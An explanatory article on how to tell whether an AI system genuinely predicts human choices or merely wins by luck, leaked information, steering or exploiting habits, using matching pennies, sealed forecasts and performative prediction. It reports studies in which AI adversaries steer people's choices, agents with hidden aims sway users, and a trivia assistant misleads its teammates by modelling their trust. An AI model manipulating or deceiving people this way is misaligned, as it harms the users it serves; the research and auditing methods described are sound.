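# Telling whether an AI system predicts human decisions or exploits patterns in them

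## What counts as anticipating a decision

Opponent modelling is the part of artificial intelligence and game theory concerned with predicting how another player, human or artificial, will act. Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, trace it to the beginnings of game theory and to early programs for games such as chess. The name comes from competitive games, but researchers now use the same methods in tutoring software, dialogue systems and autonomous vehicles. A system that predicts people well can seem to understand them, but quite different mechanisms can give that impression. A game with two coins can illustrate most of these mechanisms.

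Matching pennies has two players, Even and Odd. Each secretly turns a penny to heads or tails, and then they reveal their coins together. Even keeps both coins if they match, and Odd keeps both if they differ. The game is zero-sum because one player's gain is always the other's loss.

| | Odd shows heads | Odd shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Even shows heads | Even +1, Odd −1 | Even −1, Odd +1 |
| Even shows tails | Even −1, Odd +1 | Even +1, Odd −1 |

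Let p be the probability that Odd shows heads. Even's expected payoff is 2p − 1 from heads and 1 − 2p from tails, so heads is better whenever p is above one half. The *best response* is the action with the highest expected payoff, given a forecast of the other player's action. If Even forecasts a 60% chance that Odd shows heads, Even should show heads and can expect to gain 0.2 pennies a round.

No fixed choice is safe here, since whoever is losing would do better by switching. When both players use an *equilibrium strategy*, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. In this game, that strategy is to show heads at random half the time. In any two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum average result against any opponent. Here, a machine that flips a fair coin breaks even on average, whether its opponent is brilliant or always shows heads.

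### Explanations for a winning score

Suppose a machine playing as Even wins 60 of 100 rounds against a person and finishes 20 pennies ahead. What could explain the result?

- The machine was lucky. Random play wins 50 rounds in 100 on average, and some runs end at 60.
- Information leaked. The software received the person's choice before it committed to its own.
- The machine influenced the person, so that its own earlier moves pushed her towards a coin it was ready to match. CSIRO's *AIs influence on human decision making* (2021), a release from Australia's national science agency, describes three experiments in which a computer learned from participants' responses and then steered them towards particular actions.
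- The person has habits. People who try to be random switch between heads and tails too often, and a program that keeps count can profit from this, as a machine that the mathematician Claude Shannon built in the 1950s did.
- The machine played an equilibrium strategy and the person made plain mistakes. Matching pennies has no plain mistakes, so this explanation needs a richer game. Give the person a third option, standing the coin on its edge, which always loses a penny. If she picks it in 20 rounds of 100, a machine that only flips a fair coin wins those 20 and about half of the other 80, which makes 60, without predicting anything.
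- The machine holds an account of how this person chooses: that she wants the coins to differ, say, and reacts to the coin she saw last.
- The machine holds such an account and also keeps a running estimate of what she expects it to do next.

Several of these can be true at once. For example, a machine with a slight edge from the person's habits may also have scored higher than usual by chance.

### What a machine can represent about a player

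An *opponent model* is, by a deliberately broad definition, any representation a system uses to predict how a particular other player will act. For Albrecht and Stone, a model is any function that takes in some part of the interaction history and returns a prediction, so even a stored note that a person shows heads 60% of the time qualifies.

The simplest kind of predictor is a *regularity predictor*, which forecasts the next choice from statistical patterns in past choices without representing what the chooser believes or wants. An example is a program that counts 30 switches in a person's last 40 moves and therefore forecasts another switch.

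*Belief tracking* means keeping an updated estimate of what the other player expects or believes, as well as what she does. After showing heads four times in a row, a belief-tracking machine raises its estimate of the probability that the person expects heads again. *Theory of mind*, a term from psychology, is the ability to infer another agent's beliefs, intentions and goals and use them to predict its actions. If a person wins when the coins differ and expects the machine to show heads, a machine with this ability could infer that she will show tails.

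Players also differ in their *reasoning level*, the number of steps of "I think that you think" they take. A level 0 player does not model the other player, and a level 1 player treats the other as level 0. A person who leans towards heads out of habit is at level 0, and a machine that matches her with heads is at level 1. If she foresees this and turns to tails, she is at level 2, and a machine that predicts her switch and shows tails is at level 3. At level 5 the machine shows heads again, so its level cannot be determined from the coin alone. In practice, players seem to take few steps. Albrecht and Stone report that one group of researchers fitted a model of this kind to a large body of human play and estimated an average level of 1.5. They also report that artificial agents in rock-paper-scissors and negotiation gained little from reasoning beyond level 2.

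### From history to payoff

Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, lay out the steps between seeing and winning as a chain, for a hide-and-seek game with the same payoffs as matching pennies:

history → forecast → best response → action → payoff

In round 41, the history is the 40 pairs of coins played so far and who won each time. The machine uses it to forecast the person's next coin, say 60% heads. It then chooses the best response for its role, since Even wins when the coins match and Odd wins when they differ. After the machine acts, the person's coin determines the payoff, and the round becomes part of the history for round 42.

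A good payoff is weak evidence about the earlier links. With only two actions, very different forecasts lead to the same move: a machine that puts heads at 51% shows heads, and so does one that puts heads at 99%. To tell the two apart, one has to score the forecasts themselves. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, took up that problem for weather forecasts, and the usual measure carries his name. The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, with each outcome coded 1 or 0:

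Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

Lower is better. If heads counts as 1, a forecast of 0.6 costs 0.16 when heads comes up and 0.36 when tails does. Now take a person who shows heads in 60 rounds of 100, in no particular order, and a machine that makes the same forecast every round:

| Forecast of heads | Machine's move | Wins in 100 rounds | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | either coin, at random | about 50 | 0.250 |
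| 51% | heads | 60 | 0.248 |
| 60% | heads | 60 | 0.240 |
| 99% | heads | 60 | 0.392 |

The machine that forecasts 99% wins exactly as often as the one that forecasts the correct frequency, although its forecasts are much worse than a constant forecast of 50%. A machine that makes no forecast and always shows heads would also win 60 times.

That last machine's score can serve as a *baseline*, the score that a simpler predictor reaches on the same decisions. Against this person, a machine that wins 60 times does better than a coin flip but no better than always guessing heads, so its score gives no reason to think it does anything more sophisticated.

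Judging a prediction score requires an estimate of the best possible score as well as a baseline, because some decisions contain little that anyone could predict. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, note that 55% accuracy would be very good for stock movements but very poor for the motion of the planets. They asked online workers to make up strings of eight coin flips, told them that payment depended on the strings passing for random, and kept 21,975 strings. The task was to predict the eighth flip from the first seven. Always answering 0.5 gives a squared error of 0.25, and the better of two published theories about how people misjudge randomness reached 0.2492. To estimate the best possible score, the researchers built a lookup table with one row for each of the 128 possible sequences of seven flips, which reached 0.2441.

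The theory's gain is negligible relative to a perfect score of zero, but it is about 14% of the gain the table showed to be achievable. The table also gives a comparison for the 60 wins. If its forecasts are well calibrated, an error of 0.2441 corresponds to no more than about 58 correct guesses in 100. However, the table pooled everyone's strings, and a machine that learned one person's habits over many rounds might do better.

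In games with more than two actions, the payoff depends more closely on the details of the forecast, but winnings still don't measure predictability. *Formalizing Opponent Modeling with the Rock, Paper, Scissors Game* (2021) compares a player who plays rock, paper and scissors 60%, 30% and 10% of the time with one who plays them 60%, 10% and 30% of the time. The two are equally predictable in the information-theoretic sense, and paper is the best reply to both. But paper earns 0.5 points a round (wins minus losses) against the first player and only 0.3 against the second, who plays scissors more often.

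A system can also forecast a decision correctly but fail to act on the forecast. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, had language models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta, forecast that move correctly 96.8% of the time, but its play fell 0.97 points a round short of the best possible, almost as far as random play, which falls short by 1. Acting on its own forecasts would have cut the shortfall to about 0.05. A simple program that learned from counts made forecasts about as accurate and fell short by only 0.08.

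Those language models are now several generations old, but *EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in which agents have to coordinate, found a similar gap in newer ones. On its hard tasks, seven frontier models averaged 45% on questions about what other agents believed, yet none completed any task reliably over repeated attempts. A model that plays badly may therefore still predict well. The same may be true of people. *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (2025) examines players who failed to adapt to complex patterns in rock-paper-scissors, and says some may have trouble planning the right move even when they know the opponent's strategy.

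### A difference of degree

None of these definitions sharply separates modelling a person from exploiting her patterns. Albrecht and Stone treat "fictitious play", a procedure from 1951, as the classic early example of opponent modelling, though it is a simple model of behaviour that stores only the frequencies of the other player's past moves.

A frequency table can take recent play into account by keeping separate counts for what the person does after a win, after two heads in a row, or after any other sequence. But the number of rows grows quickly. A round of matching pennies can end in four ways, so a table that distinguishes every possible run of five rounds needs 1,024 rows. A game of 100 rounds can supply counts for at most 95 of them, leaving the rest empty. Albrecht and Stone describe one remedy, which is to use the counts from similar situations. A bolder remedy is to assume that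 the player is maximising some payoff, infer that payoff, and predict whichever new choice would maximise it.

How much this helps depends on whether anything new ever happens. Suppose a person playing Odd repeats her coin after a win and switches after a loss. Since she wins when the coins differ, she always shows the opposite of the machine's last coin. She would do the same if she believed the machine was about to repeat itself and played her best response. The habit and the belief lead to the same coin in every round, so no amount of ordinary play can distinguish them. *Formalizing Opponent Modeling with the Rock, Paper, Scissors Game* notes a similar overlap, where an elaborate pattern of reactions to wins and losses can turn out to be a simple reaction to the opponent's last move. But if the machine has just shown tails and someone she trusts tells her it will show heads next, a prediction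 based on her habit would be heads, while one based on her belief would be tails.

Changing the payoffs can have a similar effect. Suppose Even receives seven pennies instead of one when both coins show heads, with a third party paying the difference, and Odd's payoffs stay the same. A table of Odd's past choices would forecast no change in her play, and so would a model that contains only what she wants, since that has not changed. But Even now has a reason to lean towards heads, and an Odd player who expects this will play tails more often. In the new equilibrium, Odd shows heads only one time in five. Real players may not go that far, but a system without records of people playing the altered game can hardly forecast the shift unless it represents, in some form, what Odd expects Even to do.

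Riemer and colleagues argue that a system can predict perfectly without explicitly describing anyone's mental state, for example by relying on a variable that happens to correlate with the ones the other player actually uses. On their view, if the predictions are right, it makes no practical difference whether a model of the mind produced them. That seems correct as long as the correlation holds, but not when it breaks, as it does for the person who has just heard which coin the machine will show.

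## Ruling out chance, leaked information and influence

Without looking inside the machine, researchers can check whether luck, leaked information or influence explains the 60 wins. It makes sense to do this first, because if one of them accounts for the whole score, there is no prediction left to explain.

### Chance

Suppose the person's coin is truly unpredictable, with heads and tails equally likely in every round whatever came before. Each round is then a fair toss for the machine, however clever it is. The probability of winning k or more rounds out of n is

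P = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = n

where p is the chance of winning a single round and C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j winning rounds out of n. For 60 or more wins in 100 rounds at p = 0.5, the answer is about 2.8%. Many fields treat anything below 5% as statistically significant, so the machine passes.

But 2.8% is the probability that a machine without skill would score this well, not the probability that this machine has no skill. The second probability also depends on how common skill is among the machines tested. Suppose 1,000 machines take the test, and 20 of them can win 60% of rounds. About 11 of those 20 will reach 60 wins, but so will about 28 of the 980 that are only guessing, which means most of the machines that pass are guessing.

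The more systems someone tests, the more likely one of them is to score well by chance. If 20 guessing machines play 100 rounds each, the chance that at least one reaches 60 wins is 1 − (1 − 0.028)²⁰, or about 44%. The same problem arises when one system plays under 20 settings, or against 20 people, and someone publishes only the best result. One remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of attempts. With 20 attempts, a machine then needs 65 wins in 100 instead of 59. Another is to have the best performer play 100 new rounds, in which a guessing machine again has only a 2.8% chance of reaching 60 wins.

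Paul the octopus is a well-known case of selective reporting. During the 2010 football World Cup, keepers at an aquarium in Oberhausen, Germany, offered him two boxes of food marked with the flags of the teams in an upcoming match. He picked the winner in all seven of Germany's matches and in the final. The chance of guessing eight results out of eight is 1 in 256, but other zoos had animals making picks too. If about 180 animals guessed, there would be an even chance that at least one got all eight right, and people would hear about that one. Paul chose in public before each match, so he could not have been given the results. But the public had no list, drawn up before the tournament, of every animal taking part.

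A flexible stopping point also helps a machine that is only guessing. It finishes 100 rounds at least 20 pennies ahead 2.8% of the time, but an experimenter who can stop at any point during those rounds can catch it 20 pennies ahead 4.6% of the time. If she runs an ordinary 5% test after every round and plays until one comes out significant, she is certain to get a significant result given enough rounds, even though the machine is guessing. The simplest rule is to choose the number of rounds before the first one and report the result at that point, whatever it is.

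Sometimes an experimenter can't wait for a test to reach a fixed end, for instance when a company monitors a system already in use. *Anytime-valid tests* allow for this, and one way to build them is to imagine a bet. A gambler starts with one penny and, before each round, bets a fifth of his money at even odds that the machine will predict correctly. A win multiplies his money by 1.2 and a loss by 0.8. If the machine is guessing, his expected wealth stays at one penny, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 pennies is at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts. The experimenter can therefore check the results after every round and stop as soon as the gambler has 20 pennies, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm.

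This freedom makes the test harder to pass. Sixty wins and 40 losses, in any order, leave the gambler with 1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰, or about 7.5 pennies. That result passed the fixed test but is not enough for this one. A machine that kept winning at the same rate would need about 149 rounds.

### Choosing the right comparison

These calculations all use a coin flip as the baseline, but a higher baseline is usually fairer because people have habits. If the person shows heads 58% of the time, a machine that always shows heads has about a 38% chance of winning at least 60 of 100 rounds.

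A longer test can separate a machine from a good baseline, but the number of rounds grows quickly as the gap narrows. For a baseline accuracy p₀ and a true accuracy p₁, the number required is roughly

n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The 1.645 gives a one-sided test with a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a machine that truly wins 60% of rounds:

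| Baseline accuracy | Rounds needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 150 |
| 55% | about 610 |
| 58% | about 3,750 |

Hardly anyone will play 3,750 rounds of matching pennies, and someone who did would probably play the last thousand differently from the first. The gap may also be small because people are inconsistent, which limits how well any system can predict them.

The comparison needs fewer rounds if the machine and the baseline play the same ones and only those where they choose differently are counted, since the others can't distinguish them. Suppose the baseline always shows heads, while the machine shows heads in 90% of rounds and tails in the other 10%, where it is right 60% of the time. That gives the machine the two-point advantage in the table. The test is then whether the machine is right in more than half of the rounds where it shows tails, and about 150 of those are enough. Collecting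 them takes about 1,500 rounds, less than half the earlier figure.

These formulas also assume that the rounds are independent. If someone shows long stretches of heads and then of tails, luck will produce extreme scores more often than the formulas predict. When many people each play a short session, computing one score per person and comparing those scores is safer than pooling all the rounds as if they came from one source.

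### Sealed predictions

This arithmetic is only useful if nobody can change the forecasts after the fact. A *sealed prediction* is a forecast that the system records, in a form nobody can alter, before the person decides. The experimenter can use an envelope held by a third party or a cryptographic hash, which is a short string of characters that a computer derives from a text. Changing a single letter of the text would almost certainly produce a different hash. The experimenter publishes the hash before the round and the forecast after it, so anyone can check that they match.

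If there are only two possible forecasts, the person could hash each and see which one matches. The experimenter therefore adds a long random string to the forecast before hashing it, and reveals the string along with the forecast.

Someone could still cheat by sealing "heads" in one envelope and "tails" in another, then opening only the right one. To prevent this, the experimenter can number every envelope in a public register and open them all. The register also shows how many systems and settings the experimenter tried, which was missing in Paul's case. If the envelopes contain probabilities, the experimenter can use the Brier score as well as counting hits.

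### Leaked information

A forecast sealed before the decision can't draw on that decision. Without the seal, even an occasional leak can produce a good score. If the machine receives the person's choice before making its forecast in 20 of 100 rounds, it wins those 20 and about half of the other 80 by chance, for a total of about 60.

*High-speed Human / Robot Hand Interaction System* (Katsuki, Yamakawa and Ishikawa, 2015) describes an extreme case, a University of Tokyo robot that plays rock-paper-scissors against people and, according to its inventors, always wins. A high-speed camera photographs the person's hand every two milliseconds. Software converts each image to black and white, finds a fingertip, and counts the changes between black and white along a line a few pixels behind it. The count indicates how many fingers are extended, and so whether the hand is forming rock, paper or scissors.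 The robot then forms the winning shape with a mechanical hand that can close its joints by 180 degrees in a tenth of a second.

The robot responds so quickly that it seems to play at the same moment as the person. In the researchers' recording, made at 3,000 frames a second, the person took about 60 milliseconds to change the shape of her hand. The robot started about 30 milliseconds after she did and finished within another 30, so both hands were ready at almost the same time. Katsuki and colleagues put human visual recognition at about 30 frames a second, too slow to notice the delay. The 100% winning rate is the developers' own figure, which the University of Tokyo's *High-speed Flexible Robotics* (2018) repeats, and the paper reports timings instead of a count of games. Still, there is little reason to doubt that a machine able to see the hand in time will win.

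The robot skips the forecasting step in the chain from history to payoff, because it observes the person's choice and plays the best response. It would do as well against a stranger as against someone it had played a thousand times. The control is to make the robot commit to a shape before the person's hand starts to move, or to put a screen between them. The robot could then use only the person's past play.

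In a computer version of the game, the equivalent of the camera may be a programming mistake. The server might add the person's click to the history that the machine reads before requesting the machine's move. A cursor resting over one button can also reveal the person's choice. The experimenter can check the time stamps to see whether the click or the machine's move came first. She can also run rounds in which the program draws the person's "choice" at random after the machine has made its move. Nobody can predict those choices, so a machine that still beats 50% by a wide margin must be getting information it shouldn't have.

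#### Clever Hans

A person can leak the answer without meaning to. In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. A commission that examined him in 1904 found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst, who published a book on the case in 1907, then varied whether the questioner knew the answer and whether the horse could see the questioner. Hans did well only when he could see the questioner and the questioner knew the answer. Pfungst concluded that questioners leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof and straightened up when the taps reached the right number, and that Hans took the straightening as a signal to stop.

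Neither the AI system nor the person using it should know the participant's choice before the system makes its prediction. If a researcher already knows that a participant picked tails, that knowledge may affect which details she mentions when she describes the participant to a language model and asks for a forecast. Someone who does not know the choice should write the description, or the researcher should write it before the participant chooses.

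Hans couldn't add, but he could detect from a questioner's tiny movements what he was expected to do. Whether such a cue counts as a leak depends on the claim under test. A poker player can legitimately use her opponent's shaking hands to spot a bluff, but a program that supposedly predicts bluffs from betting patterns alone should not have access to a video of his hands. Experimenters therefore have to decide before the test which information the system may use.

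#### Forecasts of the past

Language models add another kind of leak, because they learn from enormous collections of text that may include the outcomes they are later used to predict. For example, a model used in 2026 to predict how a chess player answered a move in 2019 may have been trained on a record of that game. This can happen by accident, when the researcher gives the model only the moves up to that point and believes the rest is hidden.

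Restricting the test to decisions made after the model's training data ends helps, but that date may be uncertain, and developers sometimes update a model afterwards. If the model can search the web, a page written before the decision may have been edited since to mention the result. Researchers can compare the model's accuracy on decisions from before and after the end of its training data. A sharp drop at that date suggests that the model remembered the earlier outcomes, although it could also mean that the later decisions were harder to predict. Researchers can also give the model the first part of a published record and ask it to continue word for word. The record is no use as a test if the model can do this, and even a model that can't may still remember the outcome.

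The cleanest solution is to ask the system about decisions that nobody has made yet and to seal its answers. This is slow if the decisions are months away, but in a game with two coins the next decision comes within seconds.

### Steering the person

Sealing a forecast does not rule out influence, because a machine that can bring about the choice it forecasts can make a sealed forecast come true.

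The three experiments in the CSIRO release come from Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan's *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020), which calls the steering program an adversary. In the first experiment, people chose 100 times between two squares on a screen, and after each choice a smiling or sad face showed whether they had earned a cent. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay. Its goal was to get people to choose one square, the target, as often as possible. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't simply make the target better.

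The researchers built the adversary in three steps. First they trained a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of what has happened so far, to predict people's choices from records of earlier play. Then they trained the adversary against this simulated person, rewarding it each time it got the simulation to choose the target. Finally they tested the adversary on new people. During the test, the first network tracked each person's choices and passed its summary to the adversary, which used it to place the next rewards.

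The trained adversary placed rewards so that people found the target's and missed the others. It began by rewarding the target repeatedly. Once a person had settled on the target, the adversary used up its quota of rewards on the other square, where she was unlikely to find them. If she strayed, it placed rewards on the target more often for a while to bring her back. Some simulated players tended to return to the target immediately after an unrewarded try of the other square, so the adversary put a reward on the other square just after they had left it.

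In one of the other two experiments, participants had to press a key when they saw a common signal and hold back when they saw a rare one, and the adversary ordered the signals to cause mistakes. In the other, participants played ten rounds of an investment game with the adversary as trustee. In each round they received 20 units and could send some to the trustee. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the trustee decided how much to return. One version of the adversary tried to earn as much as possible, and another tried to make the final earnings equal.

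| Task | People who supplied training data | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares, 100 choices | 484 | 157 | They chose the target 70% of the time |
| Key press, 350 signals | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors on average, against 9.5 with a random order |
| Investment game, 10 rounds | 232 | 209 with the profit-seeking version, 155 with the fair one | The first earned more than a trustee making random repayments, and the second left a smaller gap in earnings |

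The profit-seeking trustee first returned a generous share to win people's trust, then cut its repayments sharply, and returned nothing in the last round.

An observer of the first experiment who did not know about the rewards could mistake steering for prediction. A program that sealed the forecast "target" before every choice would be right 70% of the time, well above chance, even though the forecast required no knowledge of the participant. A baseline taken from the participant's own choices would not reveal the steering, because always guessing the square she chose most often would also score about 70%. Showing that the preference was not there to begin with requires a comparison with people who played without the adversary.

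However, the adversary did have to predict where a person would look in order to place a reward elsewhere. It also needed the right model of the chooser. When Dezfouli and colleagues set the adversary trained for humans against a standard learning algorithm, the algorithm chose the target only 55.2% of the time, compared with 73.4% against an adversary trained on that algorithm. The adversary trained on the algorithm got simulated humans to choose the target only 58.1% of the time. But the adversary's model was a regularity predictor, which used only past choices and rewards.

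The adversary in the key-press experiment received no information about the current participant, and chose the order of the signals using only what it had learned from simulations of earlier players. The effect was modest, at about two extra errors in 350 trials, but it means that a system can influence a person without modelling her as an individual.

#### Later evidence

The task with the two squares came from a competition that *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) launched to test whether mathematical models influence choices better than psychological rules of thumb. The results, published in 2025, are the closest thing to a replication of the first experiment. The organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people, each paired with one program. As in the earlier study, each person made 100 choices, with 25 rewards on each side.

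Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, describe a hand-designed entry that got people to choose the target 69.8% of the time, almost the same rate as the learned adversary. It is based on the idea that people like regularity, so it rewards the target in an obvious pattern, with gradually longer gaps. The pattern continues as long as the person stays with the target and stops if she tries the other option. While she is confirming the pattern, the program places the other side's rewards where she won't find them. People who followed the pattern collected fewer rewards. Those with little preference for either side averaged about 28, and the rest about 24.6.

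Even schedules fixed before the session had an effect, though they could not respond to anything the person did. The best of them was about five percentage points behind. A trained neural network and a simple rule can therefore reach the same success rate, and a fixed schedule can reach most of it.

The two accounts of the competition disagree about which approach worked best. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, conclude that quantitative models were the most successful way to shape behaviour. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report that their own entry, built on a qualitative principle, beat every other program. The disagreement hardly matters for testing a claim of anticipation, because both groups found that a program can substantially shift people's choices even when the two options offer the same number of rewards.

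*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, 2025) tests influence through conversation. In its randomised trial, 233 people discussed financial and emotional decisions with one of three AI agents. One agent aimed only to help, one had a hidden aim, and one had a hidden aim plus a set of established psychological tactics. The agent with only a hidden aim could sway people as effectively as the one with the tactics. In *Learning to Lie*, an AI assistant on a trivia team learned to predict how far its three human teammates would trust it, and used those predictions to lead the team to worse answers. That assistant was modelling its teammates' trust, so evidence that a system steers people does not rule out that it also models them.

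Influence is not a safe default explanation either. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of "nudges", small changes in how choices are presented, in which the average effect fell almost to zero (0.04 standard deviations) after a correction for unpublished failures. Studies of influence suffer from selective reporting just as animal forecasts do, and anyone who claims that a machine steered a person should have to support the claim with a comparison group.

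Such a comparison might also reveal undisclosed steering. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues propose fitting a very small neural network to each person's choices and calculating where that person's preference settles if one option keeps paying nothing. When an adversary controlled the rewards in the two-option task, this resting point moved from −0.24 to +1.11 on a log-odds scale, where zero means indifference. They suggest flagging people whose resting point lies outside the normal range. An auditor would need records of comparable people who were definitely not being steered, which may be hard to find if everyone uses the same service.

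### When the forecast changes the outcome

A system's forecasts may come true just because somebody hears them, even if the system has no goals and controls no rewards. *Performative prediction* is the study of forecasts that affect what they forecast. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern saw this effect as a fundamental obstacle to predicting society, because he thought people would react to any authoritative economic forecast and so make it wrong.

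A forecast can make the outcome it predicts more or less likely. If a website predicts that someone will like a video and therefore shows it to her first, she is more likely to watch it, and the forecast is *self-fulfilling*. If a traffic service predicts a jam, drivers may avoid the road, and the forecast is *self-defeating*. A medical warning is also self-defeating when it works as intended. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that doctors predict a disease partly to prevent it. If they succeed, a forecast that was right about the danger will be counted as wrong.

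Suppose a machine playing matching pennies announces its forecast before each of 100 rounds. The person does what the machine forecast in 20 rounds and tosses a fair coin to choose in the other 80. Even if the machine picks its forecasts at random, it will be right in all 20 of the rounds where she follows the forecast and in about 40 of the coin-toss rounds, or about 60 in total. Sealing each forecast before announcing it would not change this result.

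A person playing Odd has a reason to do the opposite. If the machine announces that heads is likely and is about to show heads itself, she should show tails. Let q be the announced probability of heads, and suppose she then shows heads with probability f(q) = 0.9 − 0.8q. If the machine announces 60%, she shows heads only 42% of the time. If it corrects the announcement to 42%, she shows heads about 56% of the time. The announcement is accurate only when f(q) = q, which happens at 50%.

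*Performative Prediction* recounts how three scholars used this idea to answer Morgenstern. They showed that if the outcome changes with the forecast without sudden jumps, some forecast remains correct after people have heard it. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that accurate forecasts are always possible, and can be found efficiently, however they affect events. He adds that such forecasts are often undesirable. The 50% announcement is a mild example, because it is perfectly accurate but doesn't help a machine win.

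#### Two ways to improve a score

The usual way to evaluate a predictive model is to measure its average error on a fixed set of data. That doesn't work if using the model changes the data. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a cycle of two steps, in which developers first fit the model and its deployment then changes the population it was fitted to. The appropriate measure is the *performative risk*, the model's average error on the data that arise when the model is in use:

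PR(θ) = E[ℓ(θ; z)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's settings, z for a single case, ℓ for the error on that case, and D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results from using the model. Ordinary risk has the same form, except that D does not depend on θ.

Because θ appears twice, the model can reduce the error either by describing people better or by making them easier to describe. The best constant forecast for a person who shows heads 60% of the time has a Brier score of 0.24. If a system gets her to show heads 95% of the time and forecasts 95%, its score falls to about 0.05, even though it has learned nothing new about how she chooses when left alone. A developer who chose between versions by score alone could therefore select for influence without meaning to.

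#### Keeping the forecast away from the person

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats deploying a model as a causal intervention. A person's outcome depends partly on her characteristics and partly on the prediction itself. To measure how well a system predicts, testers must remove the prediction's influence by recording the forecasts and neither showing them to the person nor acting on them until the test is over.

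To measure influence as well, the experimenter can randomly assign people to two groups. The system forecasts everyone's choices, but only one group sees the forecasts. If the system is right 60% of the time in the group that sees them and 50% of the time in the other, the whole advantage came from influence. If rounds are independent and the risk of error is the same as before, about 300 rounds in each group are enough to detect this difference. The experimenter could instead show and hide forecasts at random within each person's session, which would need fewer people, but a forecast someone saw in round 12 may still affect their choice in round 13.

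Hiding the forecast is difficult when the machine is also the opponent. The coin it plays reveals its forecast after every round, and the person may react to that in the next. One solution is to have two people play each other while the machine secretly forecasts one player's choices. The match should be new, since a language model may have been trained on a published game. The machine can neither influence the players nor look up the result in a new match with sealed forecasts and a fixed number of rounds.

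A system could do badly on that test and still understand something about people, because a system that only watches can't try a move to see how someone reacts. The adversary in the two-squares experiment might predict poorly when it isn't allowed to give rewards, since it learned how people respond to rewards. In that case, its forecasts have to be scored while it is steering. People strayed from the target in about 30 choices out of 100, so the system can be compared with a constant forecast of a 70% chance that a person will choose the target. If the system's forecasts drop just before the choices where a person strays, by enough to earn a better Brier score than the constant forecast, then it is predicting her choices as well as steering them.

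## Prediction from habits in past choices

If luck, leaked information and influence can't explain the 60 wins, the next explanation to check is habit. Machines were already beating people at matching pennies in the 1950s by using habits in the players' past choices, and they were simple enough that a reader can follow every step by hand.

### Shannon's machine

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, described his machine in a 1953 memo, *A Mind-Reading (?) Machine*. The machine plays as Even and commits to its choice before the person chooses. Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) reprints the rules.

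The machine classifies the situation before each round by three facts: whether the person won or lost the round before last, whether she then repeated or switched her choice, and whether she won or lost the last round. This gives eight possible situations. For each one, the machine stores what the person did the last two times it came up. If she did the same thing both times, the machine predicts that she will do it again. Otherwise it plays at random.

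Partway through a game, its memory might look like this:

| Round before last | Her next coin | Last round | What she did the last two times | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Won | Same | Won | Switched, switched | Switch |
| Won | Same | Lost | Switched, repeated | None |
| Won | Different | Won | Repeated, repeated | Repeat |
| Won | Different | Lost | No record yet | None |
| Lost | Same | Won | Repeated, switched | None |
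| Lost | Same | Lost | Switched, switched | Switch |
| Lost | Different | Won | Repeated, repeated | Repeat |
| Lost | Different | Lost | Switched (seen once) | None |

Suppose she lost with heads, kept heads and lost again. Both times this happened before, she switched, so the machine predicts that she will choose tails and shows tails itself. It stores two actions for each of eight situations, which takes 16 bits of memory, the figure that the South China Morning Post's *Book review* gives.

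How often the machine wins depends on how regular she is. Suppose that in each situation she has a favourite response, and gives it with probability h, independently each time. The machine has seen the favourite twice in a row with probability h², and then wins with probability h. It has seen the other response twice with probability (1 − h)², and then wins with probability 1 − h. In the remaining cases it plays at random and wins half the time. Together these give

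P(win) = h³ + (1 − h)³ + h(1 − h) = 1 − 2h(1 − h)

| How often she gives her favourite response | Rounds the machine wins | Rounds a machine that knew her favourites would win |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 60% |
| 70% | 58% | 70% |
| 80% | 68% | 80% |
| 90% | 82% | 90% |

A person must follow her habits about 72% of the time for Shannon's machine to win 60 rounds in 100. Because its memory is so short, the machine gains little from weak habits but adapts quickly when someone changes her play.

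The machine's play is also predictable. A person who kept track of its table in her head could do the same thing twice in a given situation, then the opposite twice, and so on. The machine would then make a confident but wrong forecast every second time the situation came up. It would be guessing the rest of the time, so she would win three rounds in four.

Stories about the machine suggest that hardly anyone could beat it. William Poundstone, author of a book on prediction, told PRI's *Today your lucky day* (2014) that Nobel prizewinners visiting Bell Labs, where Shannon worked, tried the machine and none could beat it. In Mother Jones' *How Understanding Randomness Will Give You Mind-Reading Powers* (2014), he names one person who could, Shannon himself. These are anecdotes one writer told some sixty years later, and they don't include a count of games.

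Shannon places his machine closer to Edgar Allan Poe's way of playing than to that of John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, in the opening of his memo, which LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)* reproduces. Von Neumann's theory recommends random play. In Poe's story "The Purloined Letter", a schoolboy wins all his classmates' marbles at a guessing game by judging how clever each opponent is and working out what that boy will think of next. The machine is also built to outguess its opponent, but it contains nothing about how clever she is or what she is thinking.

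### Hagelbarger's SEER

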